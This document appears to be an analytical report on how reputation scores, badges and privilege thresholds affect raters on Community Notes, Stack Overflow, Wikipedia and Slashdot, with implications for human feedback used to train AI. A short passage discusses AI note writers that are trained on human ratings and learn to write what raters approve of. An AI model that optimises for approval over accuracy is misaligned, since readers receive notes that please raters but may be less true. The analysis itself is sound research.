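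The effect on estimated helpfulness depends on whether the raters' shared guess is right. Let δ be the consensus they expect for a note minus the rating it deserves once viewpoint and leniency are set aside (μ + i_n). If ρ is the same for all notes and the guesses are right on average, the algorithm's estimate of helpfulness settles at i_n + (1 − ρ)δ. With ρ at 0.7, a note with a true helpfulness of 0.45 that raters expect to do badly (δ = −0.3) gets an estimate of 0.36 and stays hidden. A note with a true helpfulness of 0.35 that they expect to do well (δ = 0.2) gets an estimate of 0.41 and appears.

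The viewpoint term also shrinks, from f_u g_n to ρ f_u g_n, so raters look less divided than they are. In the fuller version of the model, the algorithm wrongly places people with mild minority views on the majority side, which makes the minority look smaller than it is. Conformity does little damage when the expected consensus is correct, so it matters most for notes that people misjudge in advance.

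### Was the new rule the cause?

Twitter changed several things at nearly the same time. When it announced Rating Impact, it also promised more contributors and wider visibility for notes, and Poynter (2022) reports that Twitter made notes public to US users in early October, at the study's cutoff. Elon Musk bought the company later that month. Alimohammadi and colleagues mention in a footnote that Twitter also relaxed its definition of a helpful note around then, which is why publication rates rose for all topics.

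A looser definition could also widen the gap between topics without any change in how people rate. If more of the uncontroversial notes were just below the old bar, lowering it would publish more of them. The researchers' second measure counts a note as controversial if its estimated viewpoint is among the most extreme 20%. The published share of those notes fell from 14.3% to 8.0%, which a lower bar can't cause by itself. But the earlier figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 7% to 33%.

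The topic labels are also rough. The main classifier left 64% of notes without a topic and agreed with two language-model alternatives on only about 11% of the notes that both could label. The researchers counted arguments over the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial but climate change as uncontroversial. Still, both alternatives also showed controversial notes falling behind.

The timing is a bigger problem for the causal claim. The writing threshold applied only to new contributors when Twitter introduced it in September 2022. Twitter extended it to everyone else on 21 December, according to BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022). The 1,202 users whose correlation fell had all been active before October, and the comparison ended on 1 January. So most of them did not need a Rating Impact of five to write notes during most of the period in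 which their ratings changed.

These users may have cared about their scores anyway, or expected the threshold to apply to them eventually. They also already had a reason to agree with verdicts, because the 66% filter existed before Rating Impact. The comparison therefore shows, at most, what happened when Twitter made an existing reward more prominent and attached a privilege to it, not what happens when a platform starts rewarding agreement.

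Alimohammadi and colleagues compared established users with those who joined between October and January, to separate changes in behaviour from the arrival of new people. The established users moved towards the majority, while the new ones hardly moved. The researchers take this as a sign that living through the policy change made people more strategic. But the new users faced the threshold from the start. They may have conformed from their first rating, leaving no shift to observe, or the threshold may have had no effect on them, and the comparison would look much the same either way.

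The size of the shift also depends on which version of X's code the researchers used. Between the last months of 2022 and the period after, the share of established users on the minority side fell by 6.6 percentage points with the December 2022 version and by 3.0 points with a version from May 2025. Newcomers were split almost evenly between the two sides, so adding them should have raised the minority share. But positions on the scale are relative, so an influx of new raters and notes can change where the algorithm places established users even if their opinions and habits stay the same.

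The rise in prediction error is weak evidence of conformity. In the researchers' model, a rater who relies on a widely shared expectation often becomes easier to predict. If ρ is 0.5 on all notes and guesses about the consensus are as noisy as private opinions, the random part of each report has half the variance it would have under honest rating. Conformity would raise the variance above the honest level only if the guesses had more than three times the variance of the opinions. The error could also rise if ρ differs a lot between notes, because the algorithm's formula doesn't allow for that. A simpler explanation is that a small pilot had become a public product, with unfamiliar raters and a wider range of posts.

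Established users did change how they rated, which fits conformity but could have other causes. Twitter's own evidence doesn't settle the question either. In December 2022, it justified extending the threshold by saying the rule had greatly improved average note quality. If it measured quality by the verdicts, people who had learned to predict verdicts would have produced the same improvement.

X's data would allow a better test. Ratings affect a rater's score only if they come before the verdict, and raters need a score of five to earn the privilege. If the threshold causes conformity, raters just below five should adjust their early ratings toward the verdict they expect more than raters well above it do, and should return to rating by their own opinions once they have the privilege.

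### Giving predictable raters more weight

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose replacing the agreement test with a test of consistency. Their method first fits the usual model and calculates each rating's residual, the difference between the actual and predicted rating. It then calculates the variance of each rater's residuals, σ_u², and refits the model with each rater weighted by 1/σ_u². A rater whose residuals are typically 0.2 gets a weight of 25, while one whose residuals are typically 0.4 gets 6.25.

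A rater who often disagrees with the majority can keep a high weight, because the model predicts that someone with that viewpoint will disagree. The researchers tested the method on a year of ratings from mid-2023. Its mean absolute error in predicting the next week's ratings was 5.7% lower than the ordinary model's, and its median error was 28% lower. The much larger drop in the median suggests that many of the large errors remained. The test doesn't show that the published notes would be more accurate, because it only measured how well the method predicts ratings.

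The researchers prove that these weights give the most precise estimates of helpfulness in the long run, but the proof assumes that everyone reports honestly. They leave open how raters would respond to the new rule.

A predictable but biased rater would keep full weight, and might even gain some. If someone marks every note Helpful without reading it, the leniency term h_u absorbs most of this habit, so the residuals reflect only how much the notes differ in helpfulness. If those differences are typically 0.2, the rater gets a weight of 25. A careful rater might give only Helpful and Not Helpful ratings, on notes where the model predicts a 70% chance of Helpful. The variance of this rater's residuals is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which gives a weight of less than 5, about a fifth of what the rater who reads nothing gets.

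The same problem arises with a strict partisan, whose ratings the viewpoint term explains almost completely. The model subtracts most of the bias, so the partisan can't simply push favoured notes past the threshold for being rated helpful. But the remainder contains almost no information about helpfulness, and giving it a high weight pulls all notes' scores towards the average.

The new rule would also leave raters with some reason to conform. The prediction for each note depends on how others rated it, so a rater who reports the expected consensus will usually have small residuals, while one who spots an error that everyone else missed will have a large one. The method protects people who disagree consistently along the scale it already models, but it can penalise a rare and valuable objection.

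### When bad raters become the consensus

An agreement filter can remove saboteurs only while honest raters determine the verdicts. Truong and colleagues tested this by running X's public code on simulated ratings of notes whose true helpfulness they knew. Their main datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, with patterns similar to those on X.

The algorithm made many mistakes even when all the simulated raters were honest. It left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in every condition, and more than 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, nearly 80% of those it published were unhelpful. In a small test where everyone rated every note, it had missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. Many of the mistakes therefore seem to come from having too few ratings to tell a helpful note from one with lenient or like-minded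 raters.

Truong and colleagues then added bad raters who, without coordinating, marked down any note they thought good enough to publish. The filter caught most of them while they were rare. Once consistent bad raters made up about 12% of all raters, they shifted the verdicts enough that they no longer stood out as disagreeing, so the filter stopped removing them and every helpful note went unpublished. In simulations of collusion, groups making up 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes with a particular slant.

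The exact percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that bad raters can recognise a helpful note. The simulations show a weakness in the code, not that anyone has exploited it on this scale. But the weakness follows from consensus-based auditing itself, because a group large enough to change the verdict also changes the standard by which the platform judges the group.

### Hard claims get fewer ratings

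Raters may avoid difficult notes simply because rating them is hard work. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied 2,250 posts about vaccines from January 2024 to June 2025, each with at least one proposed note. They asked 382 survey participants how believable the posts were and how difficult they would be to fact-check. Posts in the easiest category had a 9.3% chance of getting a published note, compared with 5.0% in the hardest.

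People wrote just as many notes for posts that were hard to check as for easy ones, but fewer people rated those notes. The leading note on a post in the hardest category received about 25 fewer ratings than one in the easiest. Most of the missing ratings were Helpful ones, with no clear change in the number of Not Helpful ratings, which suggests that raters skipped the notes rather than objected to them. The claims that were hard to check also tended to be more believable. Posts that were both hard to check and believable got a published note only 4.6% of the time.

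Wack and colleagues considered several other explanations. They controlled for the popularity of the posts, and an automated fact-check found no clear sign that the harder claims were more often true. But the notes on hard claims cited slightly fewer sources, so lower note quality may explain part of the difference. Participants also agreed very little about which posts were hard to check. Such random disagreement would normally make a relationship look weaker, so the true effect of difficulty may be larger.

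They attribute the pattern to effort and state that Community Notes has no mechanism for rating ratings. But Rating Impact is one, and it gives raters a second reason to avoid notes on hard claims. These notes are less likely to reach a verdict that could earn raters points, and the verdict may be harder to guess. Both explanations predict that people will skip hard notes, but they would call for different remedies. A bonus for difficult work might overcome laziness, though it would do less for a rater who fears being marked wrong.

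This also complicates the earlier finding about controversial topics, because the work involved might explain some of the minority raters' move towards safer notes. However, a general dislike of effort doesn't explain why they moved more than other raters did.

### Teaching AI writers what raters like

Language models now write notes too, and human ratings determine which of their notes succeed. In an early version of this idea, De et al. (2024) had a language model write candidate notes and used a second model to predict how individual raters would judge each one. They ranked the candidates by combining the predictions from a simulated jury of raters. The second model played much the same role as a reward model in RLHF, except that it predicted the ratings of volunteers who had reputation scores of their own.

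X has since opened the system to outside developers. According to X's documentation, they can enrol an AI Note Writer, search for eligible posts and submit notes through software. The company has announced that the best-performing AI writers can work on a larger set of posts and get people's ratings of their earlier notes. AI must therefore also perform well to gain privileges, and developers can use the ratings to improve their AI writers.

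R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an evaluation of seven months of data, uses helpful status as its main outcome because only notes with that status are visible to all users. That is a sensible measure of whether a note reaches the public, but using it as a training target rewards whatever gets raters to approve a note. If raters adjust their ratings towards the consensus they expect, a model trained on those ratings will learn to write more notes like the one that rose from 0.35 to 0.41 in the earlier example, and fewer like the better note that fell to 0.36.

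A developer who wants a high success rate would also benefit from choosing posts that are easy to check, because raters give those more attention. An AI writer doesn't tire of difficult research, so it could write the missing notes on claims that are hard to check if developers rewarded it for trying. But people would still have to rate those notes, and Wack and colleagues found a shortage of ratings, not of notes.

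## Do points and privilege thresholds change how people behave?

Community Notes gave people a privilege for agreeing with verdicts. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, gives privileges for writing posts that others like, and badges for reaching activity targets, such as casting 600 votes. People vote and edit more as they get close to a badge. But when Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2022) looked at individual users in *The phantom steering effect in Q&A websites*, they found that only about 5% to 30% of the people who earned a badge had changed their behaviour to get it. Even fewer responded to the privileges in the study. It is much less clear whether the extra votes and edits are any good.

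### Points, powers and badges

Stack Overflow users earn reputation points mainly from other people's votes. An upvote on an answer earns its author 10 points, and having an answer accepted earns 15. Under the rules in *Important reputation rule changes* (2010), a downvote took 2 points from the author and 1 from the voter, and an upvote on a question earned only 5. The company later raised that to 10 and recalculated everyone's past score (*We're Rewarding the Question Askers*, 2019).

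Users gain privileges as they earn points. Stack Overflow's *A Theory of Moderation* (2009) lists many of the thresholds below, and Hoernle and colleagues describe some of the others.

| Points | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| 15 | Upvote posts and flag them for moderators |
| 125 (100 in 2010) | Downvote posts |
| 500 | Review posts by new users |
| 1,000 | See how many up and down votes a post has |
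| 2,000 | Edit any post without approval |
| 3,000 | Vote to close or reopen questions |
| 10,000 | Vote to delete questions, and use a moderation dashboard |
| 20,000 | Vote to delete answers with negative scores |
| 25,000 | See site analytics |

People therefore earn the right to judge posts by writing them. Casting votes earns no points, so the point system gives voters no reason to predict what others will say, as Community Notes does. Badges reward voting directly, but they count votes without checking them against anything. (The site does test people who review posts with known-answer items.)

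Jeff Atwood, who designed the site with Joel Spolsky, gives his reasons in *The Gamification*, on his blog Coding Horror. He thought ordinary web forums had filled with chatter because their users wanted it, and that a group left alone would not produce answers useful to strangers years later. He borrowed from Xbox achievements and eBay's seller ratings to make helping other programmers the best way to "win". Spolsky, in *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018), describes points as a way of thanking people, and admits that downvotes have made many users unhappy. *A Theory of Moderation* adds the practical reason that the system splits moderation into thousands of tiny tasks for ordinary users.

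A single score is used for all these purposes, and it works badly for some of them. The IEEE Computer Society summarises a study which found that a high score doesn't always indicate expertise. Someone who asks about a problem that every programmer eventually runs into can collect a huge number of upvotes without knowing the subject well. The incentive also runs out, because votes stop mattering to people who have earned every privilege (*The meristocracy theory of community*, 2019).

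Stack Overflow has lowered some of the barriers. It opened voting to all users through "free votes", which it sees as one of the best ways to get newcomers to return (Stack Overflow, 2025). Its *Community products roadmap update November 2025* (2025) explains that reputation had been hard for newcomers to earn. In 2026 it also dropped the 20-point requirement for its public chat rooms (Stack Overflow, 2026).

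### Speeding up as a badge approaches

Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013), in *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, modeled a person who wants a badge. The person has a preferred mix of activities, including everything they do away from the site, and is worse off when they depart from that mix. The badge benefits them at every step after they earn it, but they might leave the site for good at any step, so they would rather earn it sooner.

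In the simplest case, a person either votes or does something else. Let p be how often they would like to vote, x how often they choose to, θ (theta) the chance that they stay for another step, and Δ (delta) how much better off one more vote would leave them. If the cost is the squared distance from the preferred mix, they choose x to maximise

θxΔ − 2(x − p)²

which gives x = p + θΔ/4. When the badge is far away, Δ is small because the person may well leave before getting there. It grows as they get closer.

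Suppose someone prefers to vote 20% of the time, has a 1% chance of leaving after each step, and gets a benefit of 0.2 per step from the badge. This person votes 28% of the time with 25 votes to go, 33% with ten to go and 37% with one to go, then 20% again after earning the badge. The model also suggests that a badge should be surprisingly hard to reach, because it stops motivating people once they have it.

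Anderson and colleagues compared the model with Stack Overflow's full activity records from July 2008 to the end of 2010 for two badges, Civic Duty (300 votes) and Electorate (600 votes on questions). They lined up each person's records on the day that person earned the badge, keeping only people who were active for at least 60 days before and after it. Average voting rose well before that day and then fell almost immediately to near its old level. Most other activity stayed steady, but people approaching Electorate cast fewer votes on answers, which suggests they were moving their effort to the votes that counted toward the badge.

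Grant and Betts (2013), in *Encouraging User Behaviour with Achievements*, found a similar pattern in public logs. They compared people's edits in the two months before and after they earned each of three badges. Of the 2,726 people who earned the badge for 80 edits, 58.4% edited less afterwards. The paper also reports 72.9% for a badge that takes 500 edits and 60.6% for one that rewards edits to old posts, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of people or of edits.

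The 58.4% is not far above the 50% expected if people's activity rose and fell at random. People also lose interest in websites for reasons unrelated to badges, and Grant and Betts had no comparison group to show how many would have slowed down anyway. Their charts of individual users are more striking, showing four people who edited heavily until they reached 500 edits and then abruptly changed their behaviour. However, Grant and Betts chose those four as examples and acknowledge that most users' behaviour was less clear-cut.

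### How much of the surge is real?

Some of the rise in voting on the badge day would appear even if nobody changed their behaviour. Suppose someone casts 20 votes on one day in five, at random, and none on the others. They average four votes a day, but they can only cast their 600th vote, which earns the badge, on a day when they cast 20. A chart that lines up many such people by their badge day will therefore show a spike of five times the average.

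Hoernle and colleagues call this "phantom steering". They prove that, for someone whose habits never change, the expected number of actions on the day they cross a distant threshold is

mean + variance / mean

For the voter above, the variance is 64, so the formula gives 4 + 64/4 = 20. The illusion affects only the days right around the badge, so it can't explain a rise that lasts for weeks. To explain such a rise, the researchers used records from January 2017 to April 2019 to fit a model in which each person either follows their usual pattern or departs from it.

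Among 5,701 people who earned the Electorate badge, 63.2% showed no response to it. Another 19.8% cast more votes on the days they voted, and a separate 13.5% did this and also voted on more days. The remaining 3.5% changed only how often they were active, mostly by becoming less active after they earned the badge. The people who responded most strongly almost stopped voting after they earned it, whereas Anderson's model predicts that they would return to their normal level.

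Privileges had less effect. Hoernle and colleagues studied the thresholds at 1,000, 2,000, 20,000 and 25,000 points, and more than 90% of the people who crossed them showed no response (96% at 1,000 points). But the privilege at 1,000 points is only a more detailed view of vote counts, and the study left out the thresholds for voting and for closing questions. It's also harder to rush to a points threshold than to a badge, because points depend on other people's votes.

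The study also included a survey of 70 users, most of whom said that privileges motivated them to seek a higher score. This doesn't necessarily contradict the activity data, because the model can only detect changes within 20 weeks of a threshold. It would miss someone who contributed steadily for years because they wanted the privileges. But the survey was small, and its respondents had chosen to click an advertisement on the site.

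The clearest sign that points matter comes from Stack Overflow's 2,000-point threshold. Below that score, other users must approve an edit, and an accepted edit earns 2 points. Above it, edits take effect at once but earn nothing. On average, people who crossed the threshold almost stopped editing. Losing the reward seems to have mattered more to them than gaining the privilege.

### Different people, different responses

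Yanovsky, Hoernle and colleagues (2020), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, sorted more than 14,000 editors by how many days a week they edited and how much they did on those days. All had earned the silver badge for 80 edits. The least active group, which made less than one edit a week, sped up only slightly before earning the badge and then returned to its usual rate. The most active group sped up sharply and kept editing at a high rate for weeks afterwards.

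The researchers suggest that a first serious badge can draw some people into collecting more badges. People who went on to earn the gold badge, for 500 edits, generally edited more after silver and less after gold. But anyone who reached gold must have kept editing after silver, so this group would seem motivated by the silver badge even if it had no effect. The activity groups have a similar problem if the researchers sorted people by their whole record, because editing heavily after the badge would then make someone more likely to be placed in the high-activity group.

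Using Hoernle's method, Yanovsky and colleagues estimated that badges influenced about 38% of moderately active users but only 12% of highly active ones, even though the highly active group showed the biggest visible surge. Among the most active users, the 2,676 people with gold badges for both voting and editing had made about 43% of all the site's edits and 10% of its votes.

### More votes, but were they good votes?

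All these studies mainly count actions. Grant and Betts conclude that badges motivated people to improve the site, but they didn't check whether the edits were improvements. Complaints on the site's discussion boards suggest that some people made tiny, pointless edits for 2 points each.

Anderson and colleagues report that people's votes on questions were significantly more positive before they earned the Electorate badge than after. They don't explain why, but at the time voters lost a point for each downvote and none for an upvote, so upvoting let them reach the required 600 votes without losing points.

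Extra upvotes can make votes less informative even if every vote is honest. Suppose a voter normally upvotes 80% of the good questions they vote on and 40% of the weak ones, but upvotes 90% of the good ones and 80% of the weak ones when rushing to earn a badge. The gap between good and weak questions shrinks from 40 percentage points to 10, so a reward model trained on these votes would learn much less about which questions are good. Nobody has shown an effect of that size on Stack Overflow. Measuring it would require an independent judgement of the questions' quality, which none of these studies had.

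### Finding threshold-seekers in the data

People who work towards a threshold may speed up before it, slow down after it, and bunch just above it. Suppose a platform raises the pay of anyone who completes 500 ratings in a month. Without this rule, about 100 raters would finish in each band of ten ratings.

| Ratings in the month | Raters expected | Raters observed |
|---|---|---|
| 470–479 | 100 | 98 |
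| 480–489 | 100 | 80 |
| 490–499 | 100 | 45 |
| 500–509 | 100 | 175 |
| 510–519 | 100 | 102 |

There are 77 fewer raters than expected below the 500 threshold and 77 more above it, so about 77 people probably worked a little longer to reach it. Lifetime totals, such as Stack Overflow points, cluster above a threshold only if people slow down or stop after crossing it.

Averages can make a surge look more widespread than it is. Suppose 80 people keep casting five votes a day while 20 people go from five to 25. The average rises 80%, from five to nine, even though four in five people did nothing differently. The median would show this, because it stays at five.

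Testing false thresholds helps to separate real responses from the busy-day illusion. Yanovsky and colleagues redrew the Electorate chart as if the badge came at 500, 590 or 610 votes. At 610, the spike was much lower and voting began to fall before the false badge day, as expected if people slowed down after the real threshold of 600. The spike was higher at 500 than at 610, even though 500 votes earned nothing, so a spike alone is weak evidence that a badge changed behaviour.

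The 2019 recalculation could provide a stronger test of privileges. Someone with 200 old question upvotes gained 1,000 points without doing anything new. Researchers could compare people the change lifted just over 3,000 points with people who ended up just short. If the two groups later behaved differently, the difference would be much easier to attribute to the privilege.

None of these patterns shows that anyone rated dishonestly. Someone who casts 50 careful extra votes to earn a badge produces the same surge as someone who casts 50 at random. To detect strategic rating, a platform would also have to compare the ratings on each side of the threshold, for example by checking whether raters disagree with the majority less often just before a promotion.

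### Voting rings and other schemes

Some people raise their scores by working together. Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021), in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, read 1,697 posts from two discussion boards where users talk about how the sites work. Only 74 of the posts described a scheme. The researchers sorted these into six types:

- **Voting rings**, in which a group upvotes its own members' posts.
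- **Bounty gaming**, which misuses the points a user can offer for a good answer, for example by awarding them to a friend.
- **Revenge voting**, in which someone downvotes a person's posts to settle a grudge.
- **Badge hunting**, in which people arrange the conditions for a particular badge.
- **Edit gaming**, in which people make trivial edits for points.
- **Closing rings**, in which a group targets someone's posts for closure.

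The researchers found the posts by searching for "voting ring", so their sample can't show which scheme is most common, although they call voting rings the most prevalent because users mentioned them most. One post links collusion directly to a privilege threshold. It describes a high-scoring user who awarded bounties to help someone else reach the score needed for moderation powers.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues then tried to detect suspicious users from public data, which doesn't show who voted for whom. Their first algorithm builds a network of people who have answered each other's questions and looks for isolated groups. It flags a group if its members exchange many answers and either reply unusually fast or accept every answer. Another version looks for near-identical posts. The second algorithm flags people whose scores jump far more than average between two snapshots of the site, regardless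 of whom they interact with.

To check the results, the researchers looked at whether Stack Overflow had ever removed points from the people they flagged. They report that 60% to 80% had lost points, although the figure ranged from 41% to 87% across individual versions of the algorithms. The best version of the group algorithm flagged 111 people in 37 groups, and 73% of them had lost points. For the strictest version of the jump algorithm, the figure was 87% of a sample of 91.

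The higher figure is probably the weaker evidence, because people can lose points without doing anything wrong. When someone deletes their account, the site may remove their votes, and everyone they upvoted loses points. If one voter in 200 eventually leaves this way, a user with votes from 500 different people has a 92% chance of losing points at least once. The people the jump algorithm flagged who had confirmed removals averaged about 19,000 points, so many of them must have had a lot of voters. Only 7% of a comparison group with above-average jumps had lost points, but the researchers counted that group's removals over just three months, whereas they downloaded the full history of the people they flagged.

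The timing of the point removals strengthens the evidence for the group algorithm. In 30 of the 37 groups, at least one member had lost points, and in 80% of those 30 the site removed points while the group was still exchanging answers. A fan closing an account years later is unlikely to explain those removals. Checking for lost points can also miss offenders, because Stack Overflow deletes the records of people it bans. Votes from rings that Stack Overflow never caught may remain in the public data that AI developers have used to train reward models.

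### Wikipedia counts edits

English Wikipedia's automatic thresholds are simpler. An account usually becomes "autoconfirmed" after four days and ten edits, which lets its owner create articles and edit lightly protected pages. After 30 days and 500 edits, the account becomes "extended confirmed", and its owner can also edit pages on some of the most disputed subjects, including the Arab–Israeli conflict.

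Edits count toward the threshold without anyone's approval, even if someone later undoes them. Correcting a comma counts as much as writing a researched paragraph. This makes the threshold easier to reach alone than a Stack Overflow privilege, which depends on other people's votes. The waiting period prevents anyone from getting access in a single afternoon, but it doesn't make the edits useful.

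Wikipedia relies on people to judge intent. Its guideline on gaming the system covers unconstructive edits made to gain a higher access level, and administrators can revoke that access. A typical warning sign is a long run of trivial edits that ends soon after the 500th, followed by a sudden switch to a disputed subject. Checking only for a fall in activity could miss this, because the person may keep editing just as much. But new editors also make many small corrections in good faith, so the pattern alone doesn't prove gaming.

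### From volunteers to paid tiers

Some of this should apply to AI raters whose access to better-paid work depends on a score or count. Raters may do less of anything that stops earning credit, as Stack Overflow's editors seem to have done at 2,000 points. A few people may also account for most of the change in behavior, which could matter a great deal in AI projects, where a small group can do most of the work. In Anthropic's early work, about 20 people supplied about 80% of the data, so a change in the habits of four or five of them could have shifted the whole dataset.

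The 5% to 30% figure describes volunteers working toward a badge, so it doesn't carry over to paid raters. People who need the money could respond much more strongly, or less if the platform never told them where the threshold was. Stack Overflow's badges are also permanent, so people can ease off after earning one. A paid rater who can be demoted has a reason to keep protecting their score, so a platform might see no drop in effort after promotion even if the threshold was influencing every rating.

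The biggest difference between Stack Overflow badges and paid rating tiers is what the score measures. A Stack Overflow user can earn the Electorate badge with 600 honest votes, however unpopular their opinions. If a paid tier depends on agreement with reviewers or other raters, working harder may not be enough, and someone with unusual views may have to change their answers to qualify. The badge studies can't show how many people would do that, because the badges didn't depend on agreement.

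Voting rings work only if members can find and vote for each other's posts. An AI platform can make this much harder by assigning comparisons at random and hiding who else is rating them. Raters could still agree on a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer answer. Their ratings would then match more often, even if no one knew who had received which task.

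## Does rating the raters keep them honest?

Random assignment makes voting rings harder to run, but it doesn't show whether raters are careful. Some sites therefore check the raters. Slashdot, a technology news site, added meta-moderation, in which people judge whether raters' decisions were fair. Stack Overflow mixes tasks with known answers into its volunteers' work. Both methods can remove careless or hostile raters, but they are much less effective at correcting the ratings. On Slashdot, other moderators reversed fewer than half of the decisions that meta-moderators judged unfair.

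### Slashdot's two layers

Every Slashdot comment has a score from −1 to 5, and readers can hide comments below a score they choose. Comments by logged-in users normally start at 1 and anonymous ones at 0. A moderator raises or lowers a comment's score by one point by giving it a label such as "Insightful" or "Troll".

*Slashdot Moderation* (1999) describes how CmdrTaco, the site's founder, arrived at this system. He first chose about 25 moderators himself, then added 400 people who had posted good comments. Several dozen of the 400 lost their access almost immediately for abusing it. He then opened moderation to most regular readers, but gave each of them much less power.

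Slashdot's software picks moderators from people who have had an account for a while, read the site about as often as the average user and have good karma. Karma is a reputation score that depends mainly on how moderators have rated a person's own comments. Each new moderator gets five points, uses one per decision and loses any left after three days. According to Slashdot's FAQ, the five-point limit reduces the damage one bad moderator can do, and the time limit stops people from saving points for a discussion they want to sway.

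Meta-moderators review a random selection of these decisions. For each one, they see the comment and the moderator's label, and mark the decision fair or unfair. Their verdicts can change the moderator's karma and therefore the chance of moderating again.

### Bad moderators and bad decisions

Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, analysed two months of Slashdot's logs from the summer of 2003. The logs contained 293,608 moderations and 1,576,937 meta-moderations, more than five for each moderation. Meta-moderators agreed with the moderator 92% of the time.

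| | Raising a score | Lowering a score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all moderators' decisions | 79% | 21% |
| Verdicts that agreed with the decision | 94% | 77% |
| Unfair decisions that another moderator reversed | 34% | 40% |

Only 453 of the 24,069 moderators (about 2%) received unfavorable verdicts more than half the time. Meta-moderation could therefore identify a small group to keep out of future moderation. The logs don't show whether it made the others more honest, because the system was already running when the study began. Most moderators may have behaved well because they expected to be checked, because earlier checks had removed the worst moderators, or because they would have done so anyway.

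When meta-moderators judged a decision unfair, it counted against the moderator, but the comment's score was corrected only if another moderator found the comment and spent a point on it. Among decisions that at least two-thirds of meta-moderators judged unfair (the last row of the table), 66% of those that raised a score and 60% of those that lowered one were never countered.

Unfair downgrades were less likely to be corrected when a comment's score was already low. When a moderator unfairly marked down a comment with a score of 4, someone reversed the decision 57% of the time, compared with 25% for a comment at −1. Lampe and Resnick attribute this to a lack of attention, since moderators, like other readers, can hide low-scoring comments. Corrections also had to come quickly to be useful, because half of the comments on a typical story arrived within three hours.

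A reward model trained on these scores would therefore have been trained on many decisions that Slashdot's own users had judged unfair. Removing a bad moderator protects later labels but leaves the old ones in place. With more than five verdicts per decision, Slashdot could also have cancelled any decision that two-thirds of the meta-moderators rejected, or sent the comment to a new moderator.

### What 92% agreement can show

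Meta-moderators saw the moderator's decision first, so they could agree without forming their own view. Slashdot's current help page, *Moderation and Metamoderation*, also tells them to mark a decision fair even if they would have chosen "Informative" where the moderator chose "Insightful", because both labels raise the score by one. A "fair" verdict therefore means little more than that the score moved in the right direction.

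Some meta-moderators may not have read the comments at all. If half of all verdicts came from people who always clicked "fair", 92% agreement overall would mean that the careful half agreed 84% of the time. For decisions that lowered a score, the careful half would have agreed only 54% of the time, little better than chance. The real share of careless verdicts is unknown, but it could be large even with 92% agreement.

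A blind check, in which a second person rates the comment without seeing the first decision, would have been more informative. Careless raters would still agree sometimes, but the site could estimate how often. If both people moved scores up 79% of the time without reading anything, they would agree on about 67% of comments (0.79² + 0.21²). Agreement well above that would suggest that they were responding to the comments.

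Even blind agreement would not show that the ratings were right. Slashdot drew both layers of raters from its established users, who had learned the same customs and may have missed the same errors. If most of them believed a popular myth about a piece of software, they would think it fair to promote a comment repeating the myth and unfair to mark it down. Lampe and Resnick mainly wanted to know whether Slashdot's users shared a standard for good comments, and 92% agreement is reasonable evidence that the users did. To test whether moderation produced the right scores, Lampe and Resnick suggest asking a random sample of users what score each comment deserves. That would test the scores against the community's taste, but testing factual accuracy would require people with independent knowledge of the subject.

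Meta-moderation may also have given moderators a reason to leave bad comments alone. On average, 23% of meta-moderators' verdicts on a lowered score were "unfair", compared with 6% for a raised score, so a moderator who wanted to protect their karma was safer promoting comments. Slashdot's guidelines also told moderators to concentrate on promoting, so the high share of positive decisions doesn't show that anyone was acting strategically. The site's paid editors provide a rough comparison, because they had unlimited points and didn't need karma to keep moderating. In Slashdot's April 2003 figures, meta-moderators judged 83.6% of the editors' negative decisions fair, compared with 79.1% for everyone else. The small difference suggests that people disagree more about what deserves to be marked down than about what deserves to be promoted.

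### How people could game Slashdot, and what changed

Slashdot's FAQ explains several rules by describing the abuse they prevent. Moderators can't rate comments in a discussion they have joined, and they don't get their points back if they post in one they have already moderated. If they did, someone could use five points, wait two days for the discussion to die down, post a comment there to recover the points, and repeat this indefinitely.

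The site also capped karma, because people with huge totals could become immune to moderation. By July 2002 it had replaced the visible number with words such as "Good" and "Excellent", because users were treating karma like a video game score. "Funny" ratings also stopped earning karma. A cap still leaves some room to misbehave. O'Reilly's *Moderation Configuration Variables*, a guide to the site's software, gives a default maximum of 50 karma points and a bonus for anyone above 25. At those settings, someone at the cap could lose 24 points and still keep the bonus.

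Slashdot used karma to choose moderators, but karma could be easy to earn for reasons that had little to do with good judgement. In TurnKey Linux's *An experiment*, an undated blog post, a user describes going from neutral to excellent karma in 48 hours. He used an old account with a low user number and paid $5 to see stories early so that he could be among the first to comment. Six of his seven test posts reached the maximum score. The experiment had no comparison group, and some of the posts may have deserved their scores, since he looked up useful links for them. But posting early is weak evidence that someone can judge other people's comments fairly.

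In September 2008, Slashdot began asking meta-moderators to rate the original comment with a plus or minus instead of rating the moderator's decision. A user's bug report, *Change in metamoderation feels confusing* (2008), describes at first pressing plus to agree with the decision. Under the new instructions, doing this for a bad comment that a moderator had rightly marked down would rate the comment as good. A second opinion on each comment could have helped the site correct scores, but the change also made meta-moderation a less direct check on moderators. Slashdot's current help page still describes the older system, in which meta-moderators judge whether decisions were fair, so it is unclear which version the site uses now.

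### Why Stack Overflow added known-answer tests

Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*, studied 3.9 million edits suggested by users with fewer than the 2,000 reputation points needed to edit without approval. Reviewers had accepted 84% of them. A reviewer who approved every edit without reading it would therefore have matched the final decision about 84% of the time, and would have passed a consensus-based audit that required 75% or 80% agreement.

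Users called such people "robo-reviewers". user9517, a moderator on Server Fault, a sister site for system administrators, recalled that even blatant spam was getting through on Stack Overflow. In October 2012, the company raised the number of votes needed to accept or reject an edit from two to three on Stack Overflow and from one to two on its other sites. Some people blamed the badges the sites gave for reviewing. But Shog9, then a community manager at the company, replied in a comment on *Users with editing privileges can no longer approve edits* that complaints about sloppy approvals were older than the badges.

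Requiring more votes reduces the share of bad edits approved, but only gradually. Suppose that 30% of reviewers approve everything, while the rest reject every bad edit. If one vote decides, 30% of bad edits get through. If the decision requires two matching votes, 22% get through, and with three, 16% still do. Stack Overflow now generally requires two.

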